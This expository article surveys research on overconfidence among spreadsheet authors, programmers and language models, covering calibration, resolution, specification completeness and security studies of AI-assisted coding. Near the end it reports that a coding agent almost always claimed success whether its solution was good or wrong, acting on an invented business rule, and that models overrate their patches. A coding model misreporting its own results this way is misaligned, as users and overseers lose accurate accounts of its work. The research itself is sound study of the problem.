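# Overconfidence of Spreadsheet and Program Authors About the Correctness of Their Own Work

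## What it means to be overconfident about one's own work

In the psychology of judgement, overconfidence means being more confident that one is right than one's measured accuracy justifies. Spreadsheet and program authors show it when they rate their work as probably free of errors, but a comparison with a known answer turns up errors in much of it. Researchers have measured this in spreadsheet authors since the 1980s. It matters because confidence affects how long people keep looking for mistakes. Spreadsheet authors seldom test their finished work, and the business professor Raymond Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, suspected that overconfidence was the reason. Designers of AI systems face a related question when, as they sometimes do, they write exact rules for what a system should do and then have to judge whether the rules leave anything out.

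In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to work out a bid for building a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, in either brick or lava rock. A crew of two works three eight-hour days. Each worker earns $10 an hour, and fringe benefits add 20% to the wages. Brick costs $2 a cubic foot, lava rock costs $3, and the bid must add 30% to the expected cost. Panko's solution has 25 cells and gives a bid of $1,373 for brick and $1,685 for lava rock.

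The students' most common mistake, accounting for 11 of their 30 errors, was forgetting that the crew has two people. An author who makes this mistake counts 24 hours of labour instead of 48 and bids $998 for the brick wall. The volume, materials and profit formula are all correct. This author might understandably put the chance of an error in the sheet at 5%, since the sheet looks finished and $998 seems a plausible price for a wall. But the job costs $1,056, so a bid meant to include a 30% profit would lose the company $58.

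### Measuring correctness and confidence

Panko could see such errors because he had a worked solution. In 1996 he compared each student's sheet with it and, where the bottom line differed, traced and corrected the errors until the sheet came out right. In the 2003 experiments he marked a sheet correct if its final values equalled those of the standard solution, and incorrect otherwise. He decided against counting errors because many sheets had none, a few had a great many, and three students' income statements were too unlike income statements for their errors to be counted. Under this measure, one error counts the same as ten, and a sheet with two errors that cancel out would pass. Still, it measures what most authors have in mind when they say how sure they are, which is whether the final number is right.

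Auditors who examine spreadsheets from working companies usually have no known correct solution to check against, so they have to decide for themselves what counts as an error, and their definitions differ. Among the earlier studies Panko lists, one audit counted only errors big enough to require extra tax payments and found them in 11% of 273 spreadsheets. Another counted any value that was off by at least 5% and found such values in 91% of 23 spreadsheets. Because the definitions differ, comparing these figures can't establish which authors were more careful or more overconfident. Laboratory tasks with a known answer are less realistic, but they allow errors to be measured much more consistently.

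Confidence is harder to measure than correctness. The older studies asked authors to rate their confidence. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine highly experienced developers built three spreadsheets each and on average called themselves "quite confident" of the results, yet 63% of the sheets had errors. Panko points out that "quite confident" was only four on a scale of five, which may mean no more than moderate confidence. That rating is hard to compare with the 37% of sheets that were right. It could be read as 80%, or as 75% if the scale starts at one, because four is then three quarters of the way up. A developer who thought the odds were only a little better than even might also have honestly chosen it.

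Panko asked his students to estimate, from 0% to 100%, the chance that they had made an error in their spreadsheet, which he called the expected error probability. Subtracting this figure from 100% gives the author's stated chance of being correct, which can be compared with the share of spreadsheets that are correct. Panko was not certain that people asked directly for their chance of being correct would give the same figure, so he suggested that later studies put each question to a different group and compare the answers.

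### The gap, calibration and resolution

Overconfidence is the mean stated probability of being correct, as a percentage, minus the percentage that is correct. A negative result means underconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, used this measure on general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more people. Twelve people without training in probability gave an average of 74.1% and got 68.4% right, so they were overconfident by 5.7 points. In Panko's first 2003 experiment, students who worked alone put the probability of errors at 18% but made them in 86% of cases, a gap of 68 points.

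If ten authors each build one spreadsheet and say they are 90% sure it is right, but only six of the spreadsheets are right, the group is overconfident by 30 percentage points, the difference between its mean confidence and the share correct. This result does not show which of the ten were overconfident. An author who said 90% and was wrong may just have been unlucky, since well-judged 90% statements are wrong one time in ten. Plous explains in *Overconfidence*, a chapter of a 1993 textbook on judgement, that reliably assessing one person takes hundreds of judgements. Panko's experiments collected one or two spreadsheets from each student, so they can show that a group is overconfident, and by how much, but they show very little about any one member.

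Calibration is a stricter standard than a gap of zero because it requires stated probabilities to match actual frequencies at every level. Of the pieces of work that authors rate 90% likely to be correct, about 90% must be correct, and of those they rate at 60%, about 60%. In an example from Plous, someone is 60% sure of half their answers and 100% sure of the other half, and gets 80% right in both halves. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the gap is zero, yet they are underconfident by 20 points on the first half and overconfident by 20 points on the second. The overconfidence is the greater worry, because people have no reason to check what they feel certain of. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained subjects showed a similar pattern. Their overall gap was under six points, but they claimed complete certainty on 22% of their answers, and 15% of those answers were wrong.

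Resolution is how well confidence separates correct work from faulty work, whatever the average level of confidence. The ten authors' answers have no resolution, because the four who are wrong said 90%, just like the six who are right. A manager with time to recheck four sheets would have no reason to choose one over another. If the six who are right had said 96% and the four who are wrong had said 81%, the mean would still be 90% and the gap still 30 points, but rechecking the sheets of the four least confident authors would find every faulty one. If all ten had said 60%, the group would be perfectly calibrated, but their answers would not help the manager choose which sheets to recheck.

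Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow an example of this last kind from Liberman and Tversky. A doctor who says that every baby has a 50% chance of being a boy is right about the frequency but tells the parents nothing about their own baby's sex.

The wall experiment seems to be a case of confidence without resolution. Panko asked the students 36 questions that might have distinguished those with correct sheets from those with faulty ones, including how confident they were that the sheet was accurate. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups, though with only 27 faulty sheets he could have missed a weak relation. Three of the 36 questions did show a significant difference. In one, students with errors put the best number of people for the job at 1.7 on average, against 1.3 for students without errors, and Panko took this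 as a sign that the students with errors were slightly less confident. That is weak evidence, because 36 questions at the usual 5% threshold should produce about two such differences by chance.

### Other people's work and harder tasks

Authors can also wrongly believe that their work is better than other people's, which is called overplacement. Moore and Healy argue in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers have often treated overplacement as interchangeable with overconfidence as defined above, although the two tend to go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they have done but also mistakenly believe they have done worse than others. For example, most people rate themselves below the median at juggling. On easy tasks, people underestimate how well they have done and mistakenly believe they have done better than others.

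To measure overplacement, Panko also asked his students how likely it was that other students had made an error. If everyone judged accurately, the average estimates for oneself and for others would match, because both describe the same group. In the first of the two 2003 experiments, students who worked alone expected others to do somewhat worse than they had done themselves. In the second, students expected others to do better. Students were heavily overconfident about their own work in both experiments, so authors who greatly overestimate their own correctness don't necessarily think they are better than their colleagues.

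The gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how hard the task is. As tasks get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does, so overconfidence is greatest on hard tasks. This is called the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed it with 500 questions, each involving two numbers (two populations, two distances or two dates). They assumed that a question gets harder as the two numbers get closer, and used this to sort the questions into an easy and a hard half before anyone answered. People got 81% of the easy half right and 58% of the hard half. Among the untrained subjects, confidence fell on average only 0.37 times as far as accuracy did. On the easy half, ten of these twelve subjects were underconfident.

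At that rate, if a harder task left only two of the ten spreadsheet authors right instead of six, their confidence would fall from 90% to about 75%, and their overconfidence would grow from 30 points to 55. Panko expected a good deal of overconfidence in spreadsheet work because the error rates suggest that it is a hard task. The hard-easy effect may not be evidence of how people think, though, because Merkle showed mathematically in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that almost all judges will display it, including perfectly calibrated ones.

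### When the work is a rule instead of a number

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Verification software can check whether a program satisfies a specification. A reward function scores what a system does, and developers use it to train AI systems by adjusting them towards higher scores. Either becomes a formal objective when developers use training or another method to make an AI system satisfy it.

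Suppose someone wants a list of wedding guests in alphabetical order and writes this rule: no name may come earlier in the alphabet than the name above it. The rule is correct, in the sense that it requires only what the person wants, but it is incomplete. A specification is complete if every behaviour that satisfies it is acceptable to the people it was written for, and a list with half the guests missing satisfies this rule, as does a blank page. A reward function that checked only this rule would reward a blank page. The author also needed to require that the sorted list contain exactly the names on the original. They could reread the rule many times without noticing the omission, because what it does require is correct.

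Researchers use the word "complete" differently. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on turning what users want into checkable specifications, uses it in roughly the sense above, for a specification that rules out incorrect programs. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reverses the terms, calling a specification "complete" if it admits everything the user intended and "sound" if it admits nothing else. By those definitions, the wedding rule is complete but unsound. *SpecRL* (2026) defines completeness as a relation between a specification and an existing program, without reference to what anyone wanted.

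Overconfidence about a specification is calculated as before, with "complete" in place of "correct". If ten authors are each 90% sure that their rules leave nothing out, and six sets of rules are complete, the gap is again 30 points. Counting the complete sets is harder than getting the equivalent number for the wall. Verification doesn't help, because it checks the program against the specification, not the specification against the intent behind it. *SpecRL* includes the extreme case of a specification that any program would satisfy, which always passes verification but conveys nothing about what the program should do. According to *Intent Formalization*, only the user can say whether a specification is right.

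Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing tasks for which other people have already worked out the right and wrong answers. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI systems turn informal descriptions into specifications, takes its material from a programming-contest site, including inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. A faithful specification must accept every correct input-output pair and reject every incorrect one. In one task, the program must return the position of the first occurrence of an element in a sorted list. A specification that also accepts the position of a later occurrence fails the test, even though it accepts the correct answer.

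## How sure spreadsheet authors are, and how often they are right

The spreadsheet experiments that compared authors' confidence with a known answer all found overconfidence. The amount varied considerably with how the researchers asked and how hard the task was, and later summaries of one experiment report different amounts.

### Nine experienced developers

*Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory*, by Kruck and Sheetz, reports that the nine developers in Brown and Gould's 1987 experiment were IBM professionals with one to five years of experience. The developers thought the three word problems were simpler than their usual work, but all nine made at least one error. Brown and Gould filmed them and recorded their keystrokes. Most of the developers spent little time planning before they started to fill in cells.

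Sources disagree on how many of the 27 spreadsheets were faulty. The 63% quoted above is Panko's figure, which he repeats in a later book chapter, *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*. Kruck and Sheetz give 44%. These percentages correspond to 17 and 12 spreadsheets. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, write that Brown and Gould observed 17 errors, 15 of which led to wrong numbers. Judging from the arithmetic, the 63% is probably the number of errors divided by the number of spreadsheets, and the 44% is the share of spreadsheets that contained errors. Seventeen faulty spreadsheets with one error each would also give 63%, but that would leave the 44% unexplained.

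If "quite confident" means 75% to 80% sure, the developers were overconfident by about 40 points if 63% of the spreadsheets were faulty, and by about 20 points if 44% were. Neither estimate is very reliable because the rating is so vague. The finding that nobody completed all three problems without an error does not depend on the disputed percentage. If the developers were 80% sure of each spreadsheet and their confidence was accurate, each would have had about an even chance of getting all three right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 51%), and four or five of the nine would have done so.

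The trade magazine Design World reports that the median reply was "very confident", a stronger phrase than the one Panko quotes.

### Students and an income statement

For the first of his 2003 experiments, Panko recruited 80 management information systems students who had all taken one course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them heavily. He excluded accounting and finance students because they would have known too much about the task. He randomly assigned 35 students to work alone and the other 45 to work in groups of three. Those working alone shared a monitored computer room, while each group had its own room and one computer.

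The task was a two-year income statement for a company that sells microwave slow cookers to restaurants. In the first year the company sells 3,000 cookers at $200 each, and each cooker costs $40 in materials and $25 in labour. The owner draws $80,000, a manager earns $60,000, and three salespeople earn $30,000 each. Factory rent is $3,000 a month and the tax rate is 25%. Several figures change in the second year, including the price, which rises by 10%, and sales, which rise to 3,200. A straightforward reading of the problem gives a net income of $104,250 in the first year and $172,650 in the second.

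The arithmetic is easy, but there are many places to make a mistake. An author who enters the year's rent as $3,000 instead of $36,000 gets a first-year net income of $129,000. That is also a believable profit for a small company, so the result gives the author no reason to check it.

After building the spreadsheet, the students estimated the probability that they had made an error. The estimates of those who worked alone averaged 18%, and Panko's survey of the field, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), gives the median as 10%. At least 18 of the 35 students must therefore have been at least 90% sure that their work was correct. If their confidence had been justified, at most about one in ten of them would have been wrong. But 30 of the 35 students (86%) had made an error, so even if all five correct spreadsheets came from this group, at least 13 of the 18, or more than seven in ten, were wrong.

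When Panko presented the results to one class, the students were amazed. He then asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few who had done the task correctly. Well over half did, even though they had just learned how rare success was. The share who succeeded is given as 18% in his 2003 paper and 14% in the survey from 2000. The 14% must be right, since 86% of the solo authors made errors, and the 18% looks like the average estimate, given by mistake. If this class did about as well as the whole sample, at least seven in ten of those who raised a hand had a faulty spreadsheet. A show of hands is a rough measure, though, because some students may have copied their neighbours or been unwilling to admit in public that they had probably failed.

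The 68-point gap between 18% and 86% may be too small because of how Panko worded his question. He asked about an error made when building the spreadsheet, which could include errors that the author had already noticed and fixed. A student who typed the wrong price and then corrected it could honestly have answered 100%. If some students read the question this way, the 18% overstates how likely they thought it was that an error remained, and the true gap is larger.

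Another ambiguity has the opposite effect and could account for part of the gap. A student might have taken "error" to mean a typing mistake or a broken formula. If that student had misread the problem, for instance by taking $30,000 as the combined pay of all three salespeople, the spreadsheet would be wrong without containing what the student considered an error. Such misreadings could hardly account for most of the gap, because the show of hands was about doing the task correctly and produced much the same answer.

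### Groups of three

The groups estimated their chance of making an error at 13%, but 27% of them made one. The comparison below restates both sets of results as chances of being right.

| | Average stated chance of being right | Share that were right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 82% | 14% | 68 points |
| Groups of three | 87% | 73% | 14 points |

The gap between confidence and results was 54 points smaller for groups of three than for students working alone. The groups were five points more confident, but their results were 59 points better. Panko also reports that 4.6% of cells had errors when students worked alone, compared with 1.0% in groups. He saw the pattern as an instance of the hard-easy effect. On that view, working in threes made the task easier, so nearly the same level of confidence was closer to the truth.

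The 14-point gap for groups is much less certain than the 68-point gap for students who worked alone. Panko reported the groups' gap as statistically significant, but his test, which he called "standard but imperfect", only checked whether the actual error rate lay within the margin of error around the average estimate, and it treated the 27% as exact. That 27% was four spreadsheets out of 15. If every group had a 13% chance of an error, four or more spreadsheets would be faulty about one time in eight. Two fewer would have nearly closed the gap. The experiment therefore can't establish that groups of three are overconfident, although it gives good evidence that they make fewer errors than students working alone. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap for students who worked alone, because an 18% chance of an error each would have produced about six faulty spreadsheets out of 35, and there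 were 30.

### Writing a formula and giving an example

A third experiment suggests that the same people can be overconfident about one way of solving a problem and not about another. In *A novel approach to formulae production and overconfidence measurement to reduce risk*, Thorne, Ball and Lawson (2004) gave 57 students five increasingly difficult university grading tasks. In a typical task, a student with less than 40 in either the exam or the coursework fails, and everyone else gets a pass, merit or distinction according to the average of the two marks. The participants first wrote a spreadsheet formula for each task, then went through the same tasks again and gave example marks for each grade, such as 60 and 58 for a merit.

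80% of the formulas were wrong, while 98% of the examples were right. A formula that used only the average would give a merit to a student with 80 in the exam and 30 in the coursework, who should fail. Someone can give 60 and 58 as an example of a merit without having thought about that student.

After each round, the students rated their confidence and the difficulty of the tasks from one to five. Thorne and colleagues averaged the two ratings and compared the result with a mark, which ranged from five for an answer with no errors to one for an answer with four or more. They counted a student as overconfident when the self-rating was higher than the mark. The students were clearly overconfident about their formulas and about right when they gave examples. They did rate the formulas as harder than the examples, and the later tasks as harder than the earlier ones, but their ratings varied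 much less than their results.

However, the measure exaggerates the contrast between formulas and examples. The formulas had four mistakes on average, which earns the lowest mark, so anyone who rated themselves above the bottom of the scale counted as overconfident. The examples were nearly all perfect, which earns the highest mark of five, and students could not overrate a perfect example. The students also gave their examples after they had worked through every task once. The experiment is therefore better evidence that students overrate their formulas than that they judge their examples well.

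### Does confidence pick out the correct spreadsheets?

In Panko's wall experiment, the students' confidence did not distinguish correct spreadsheets from faulty ones, and neither did their opinions of themselves or of the task. They rated their spreadsheet expertise at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, with no difference between those who had made errors and those who had not. 85% said their knowledge was adequate for the task, and the rest said it was barely adequate. The students with faulty spreadsheets found the problem slightly easier, rating its difficulty at 2.13 on a five-point scale against 2.25 for the others, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

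Panko concluded that errors have a strong random element, so the people who made them this time might build correct spreadsheets next time. This would explain why students' confidence was such a poor guide to whether their spreadsheets were correct. Someone who has overlooked the second member of the crew feels no different from someone who hasn't, and most students with faulty spreadsheets failed to correct them in the debugging phase. But randomness doesn't explain why the students were too confident overall. If errors occur more or less at random in 38% of spreadsheets, every student should have been only about 62% sure.

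In *Self-efficacy, confidence, and overconfidence as contributing factors to spreadsheet development errors*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hawaii, Takaki (2005) found that among people with high confidence, those who also had high self-efficacy made fewer errors than those with low self-efficacy. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a certain kind of task, while confidence is their belief that a particular piece of work is right. Suppose two colleagues are both 95% sure of their budgets, but only one thinks she is good with spreadsheets. By this result, a manager with time to recheck one budget should choose the other colleague's.

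Takaki's finding fits poorly with the wall experiment, where self-rated expertise made no difference. But Takaki compared only people who were confident, while Panko compared everyone who made an error with everyone who didn't. Even if Takaki is right, an author who makes fewer errors than other confident authors may still be right much less than 95% of the time. Takaki also had some participants think aloud as they worked, and observed little design or analysis and very little testing, so their confidence seldom came from checking their work.

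### Authors at work

All the percentages for the gap come from students. The evidence suggests that people who build spreadsheets for a living are at most modestly more accurate. Among the experiments that Panko tabulates, the wall task produced errors in 35% of the spreadsheets built by 102 undergraduates, 35% of those built by 26 business graduate students with little experience of building spreadsheets at work, and 24% of those built by 17 graduate students with a lot of it. Panko found no significant difference between the groups, but 24% of 17 is only four people, and a real advantage of ten points or so would be hard to detect in so small a group. The best evidence that experience doesn't prevent overconfidence comes from Brown and Gould's nine developers, though they rated their confidence on a five-point scale, not as a percentage.

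The length of the tasks is a more serious limitation. Powell and colleagues warn that spreadsheets in organisations are typically large, take a team a long time to build and are used repeatedly, whereas those in experiments are small, built quickly by one person and hardly ever used. These differences could make the gap between confidence and accuracy wider or narrower in organisations. A larger spreadsheet has more places for an error, but a team that uses it every month has more chances to notice that a total looks wrong, and may have good reason to be more confident. All the participants in these experiments also wrote their own formulas. Someone who asks an AI model for a formula is judging work they did not do, and the experiments give little indication of how sure such a person would be or how often they would be right.

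Field studies seldom measure confidence and correctness in the same people. A 1987 audit by Davies and Ikin, which covered 19 working spreadsheets from ten organisations, came close. Kruck and Sheetz report that only five of the spreadsheets were free of errors and four had major ones, including a mistake of seven million dollars. Panko lists this audit among the studies in which authors were highly confident, but gives no figure for their confidence. Error rates are also hard to establish because auditors define errors differently, though Powell and colleagues note that no study that examined the spreadsheets themselves found errors to be rare or unimportant.

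Interview evidence on how sure people feel is more mixed. Nardi and Miller concluded from their interviews that spreadsheet users are "very self-conscious about the probability of error" and routinely track errors down before they do harm. If that were true of most users, overconfidence would be a much smaller problem at work than in the laboratory. Powell and colleagues object that Nardi and Miller relied on what the developers told them and did not audit any spreadsheets. An overconfident author would also say that they catch their errors in time, so the interviews can't show whether users are overconfident.

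Caulkins and colleagues interviewed managers in organisations that rely on spreadsheets. Of the 44 who answered a question about risk, 25 agreed that spreadsheet errors are a significant threat to decisions, and ten used spreadsheets to inform decisions but were not particularly concerned. The students at Panko's debriefing show that someone can see a danger in spreadsheets generally and still be sure of their own.

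Surveys of spreadsheet users mostly ask about skill. In surveys by the Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth College, which had drawn 1,597 responses by March 2006, 54% of users said they had extensive experience with spreadsheets and another 39% called themselves very experienced, with high expertise. Almost half said that spreadsheets were critical to their job. Design World describes a study of scientific researchers, none of whom had taken a course in building spreadsheets. Almost three-quarters of them rated their Excel skill as intermediate, which the scientists who ran the study thought suggested overconfidence. They may be right, but people can become reasonably skilled without a course, and the ratings can't show overconfidence unless someone also tests the skill. The same is true of the Tuck surveys, where many users may well have been as experienced as they said.

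*The Paradox of Spreadsheet Self-Efficacy* (2024) examines whether self-efficacy predicts how much spreadsheet users share what they know, which is a separate question from whether their spreadsheets are correct. *How do you even know that stuff?* (2025) studies what keeps users from sharing their expertise, and is more relevant to the consequences of misplaced confidence. Two of the five most commonly reported spreadsheet errors occur when users miss mistakes in a spreadsheet they inherited or badly misread its results. Often only the person who built a spreadsheet knows enough to maintain and interpret it. If that person is wrongly sure it is correct, a colleague who takes it over will have trouble finding the mistakes.

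## How sure programmers and language models are of the code they write

Programmers, like spreadsheet authors, tend to be surer of their work than its quality justifies, and the clearest recent evidence concerns security. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website and gave each two Java functions to finish. One function opens an encrypted connection to a server. The other uses OAuth, a system for granting limited access to an account, so that a desktop program can count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and the other without AI. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing, so 22 developers did each task with Copilot and 22 did it without.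 They told all the developers beforehand that the code would be judged on security as well as on whether it worked.

No program the researchers assessed was fully secure. All 44 connection programs worked, but none checked that the server's certificate, a signed statement of its identity, named the server the program had asked for. An attacker with a valid certificate for some other site could therefore pose as the server. Thirty-seven of the 44 also used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or left the version unspecified. In the Gmail task, the researchers assessed only programs that ran or needed minor fixes to run, and none included the "state" value that protects a user's session from forged requests.

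After each task, the developers said how far they agreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely".

| Answer | Connection, no AI | Connection, Copilot | Gmail, no AI | Gmail, Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed or strongly disagreed | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Neutral | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Agreed | 9 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Strongly agreed | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Developers agreed or strongly agreed that they had solved the task securely in 62 of the 88 answers, and they admitted that their code was insecure in only 11. All 62 were wrong, apart from any whose Gmail program was too broken to assess. "Agree" is as hard to turn into a percentage as the "quite confident" of Brown and Gould's developers, but when nothing is correct, a group's overconfidence equals its average confidence, so the gap must be large on any ordinary reading of "agree". On the Gmail task without Copilot, 14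 developers agreed that they had solved the task securely, but only ten programs worked fully, so at least four of the 14 had written a program that didn't.

Copilot had no significant effect on these ratings. Three developers said their code was insecure when they used it, compared with eight when they didn't, but the number who believed their code was secure was 31 out of 44 in both cases.

"Fully secure" is a demanding standard, and some authors may have meant only that their code was good enough for an exercise. The result also depends on the criteria. If the connection task had not required the certificate-name check, at most seven of the 44 programs would have counted as secure, still far fewer than the 31 whose authors said they were. The requirement about protocol versions is more debatable, because it also fails programs that left the choice to Java's default settings, which may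 be safe. If both requirements were dropped, only the three programs that accepted any certificate at all would have failed. But an attacker could exploit the missing name check, and the developers knew that security was part of the test.

### Does an AI assistant make authors surer?

An earlier experiment had more worrying results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. A random 33 of them could use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 could not. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 36% of them, compared with 7% of the other group, left their code open to SQL injection, in which an outsider types a database command into an ordinary input field and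 the program runs it. On every task, the group with the assistant also rated its own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs.

These findings rest on small samples. When Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and controlled for experience, the effect of the assistant on security fell just short of the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.056). In their most striking comparison, among people who wrote insecure encryption code, those with the assistant rated their belief that they had solved the task securely at 3.5 on average, against 2.0 for those without it. But only two of the 14 people without the assistant wrote insecure encryption code, so the 2.0 is an average of two ratings.

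The two studies differ in ways that could explain why only the earlier one found an effect of AI. Perry and colleagues tested an older model on less experienced people, and their unassisted group wrote a fair amount of secure code, so there was room for the assistant to make security worse. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, the unassisted code was already insecure throughout. Each of their developers used Copilot on some tasks and not on others, so the comparison on any one task is between two separate groups of 22, too few to detect a modest effect.

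The study of professionals had no secure programs to compare, so it measures overconfidence clearly but can't show resolution. Perry and colleagues could compare secure and insecure answers, and found that people with secure answers trusted the assistant less. On a task about restricting access to files, people with secure answers rated their trust at 1.5, against 4.0 for those with insecure answers. Only about four people who used the assistant solved that task securely, so this is at best a hint that well-placed doubt goes with better code.

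A larger study of professionals is consistent with the newer result. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers write part of a small web application with user accounts, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. They checked the 138 working programs for five common weaknesses. Programs written without AI avoided an average of 1.8 of the five, compared with 2.1 for the free version and 2.3 for the paid one. All three groups rated the security of their own solutions about the same, averaging between 5.2 and 5.5 on what appears to be a seven-point scale. Developers therefore probably overrate the security of their code with or without an assistant, but the evidence that an assistant makes them surer is much weaker.

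Jost and colleagues found that how capable developers felt of writing secure software also did not predict how secure their programs were. General programming experience did predict it, modestly. In Panko's wall experiment, students likewise rated their expertise about the same whether or not they made errors.

In interviews, developers sound much more cautious about AI-written code than these ratings suggest. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed 27 software professionals, who mostly mistrusted the assistants' suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check a colleague's code. As in Nardi and Miller's interviews with spreadsheet users, nobody audited the participants' work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compared what developers said with what they did. Most of its 14 developers did not fully trust AI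 on security, and they typically rated their trust between four and seven out of ten. Yet when they coded with an assistant, none mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't pointed out.

### What running a program can reveal

The developers in the study by Jost and colleagues were much better at judging whether their programs worked than whether the programs were secure. They rated how well the programs worked at between 6.3 and 6.8, and 87% of the programs worked. Developers can find out whether a program works by running it, but they learn little about its security by running it with ordinary inputs.

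Programmers differ in how much they need to run a program before they trust it. *How do students test software units?* (2021) found that 24% of students agreed that they know their own program works well once they have run it several times and got correct output, compared with half of the students in an earlier survey by Kolikant. Kolikant had also found that 69% of college students were satisfied with a complicated calculation if the output looked reasonable, and that 31% were sometimes so sure of a program that they saw no need to run it once it compiled. Hardly any of the later students agreed with either statement. Neither survey measured how often the students were right, but a reasonable-looking result is weak evidence of correctness, because a wrong one, such as the $998 bid for the brick wall, can look reasonable too.

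Testing can correct a false belief only if the fault changes something that the author sees. Perry and colleagues describe a participant who asked the assistant for code to sign a message. The code didn't run, and within minutes the participant learned from the error messages that it needed another library. The participant added the library, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the program. It signed messages correctly but insecurely, and no test of whether the signature was correct could have revealed the insecurity.

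Missing checks are especially hard to notice by trying out the code. Suppose a developer writes code that adds a student's name to a database, tries it with "Ana" and "Ben", and sees both names in the table. The code may still be open to SQL injection, but the developer will see that only by entering a name that contains a database command, and someone who thinks of trying this has probably already protected the code against it. Similarly, a program that never checks the name on a server's certificate connects normally to the right server, so the developer would notice the fault only if the program connected to an impostor.

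The two security studies of professionals fit this account. In the web application, over 90% of programs were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a user's browser send commands to the application without the user's knowledge. Only four developers told Jost and colleagues they had taken measures against it, and none described it as a difficulty. In the connection task, Java checks by default that a recognised authority issued a certificate, and only three of 44 developers turned this check off. Developers had to add the check on the certificate's name themselves, and none did. Mousavi and colleagues concluded that security software should be safe by default, which would leave authors with less to remember.

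Two developers in that study asked Copilot about security on their own initiative. One received a list of recommendations for the Gmail program but did not act on them before leaving the task. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected this when the developer asked it to double-check. The researchers later added a request for a security review to the 38 chat sessions they still had. Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 faults in the protocol version and 42% of the missing name checks. In the Gmail programs, it neither fixed nor mentioned the missing "state" value.

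Language models that write and run code on their own, usually called coding agents, get the same uneven feedback. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) had an agent carry out tasks in business-management software. A wrong field name produced an error message straight away, but a broken business rule usually produced none. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. In one case it acted on an invented rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, and the code ran without an error message.

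### How models' stated confidence compares with results

Overconfidence is easier to measure in models than in professional developers because researchers can ask a model how confident it is, as a percentage, after every task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. One copy of the model wrote a set of code changes (a patch). A second copy, with read-only access to the code, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct. Hidden tests were used to check whether it was.

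| Model | Average stated chance of success | Patches that worked | Resolution (50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The gaps range from 34 to 55 points, smaller than the 68-point gap for Panko's students who worked alone. Resolution, in the last column, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful patch got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. All three models' resolution was close to chance. Gemini's estimates clustered near 100% whether or not the patch succeeded.

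The copy of the model that reviewed the patch had no record of writing it, so it was more like a colleague with identical training than an author. The tasks were also hard, with fewer than four patches in ten succeeding, and large gaps between confidence and success would be expected at that rate because of the hard-easy effect. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) used 1,140 shorter Python tasks and asked models to estimate their chances before they began. Every model was again overconfident. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, and overconfidence seemed to be declining across Claude models, but not across GPT or Llama models.

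Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the models' estimates. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before any code existed, and these had slightly better resolution for all three models, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser, the model first put the chance of success at 45% because it might not know the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. The researchers suspect that a coherent-looking solution draws attention away from what made the problem difficult.

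Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its work to 17% at three quarters, ten points below its true success rate. The later average was closer to the true rate, but the estimates fell about as much on tasks that ended in success as on those that ended in failure, so the later estimates were no better at identifying the failures.

Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This narrowed the gap for every model, by 13 to 15 points. In one example, a patch that was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates almost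 equally for good and bad patches, by 11 and 12 points, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have worked as well. For the other two models, it lowered estimates more for bad patches, but the difference was not statistically significant.

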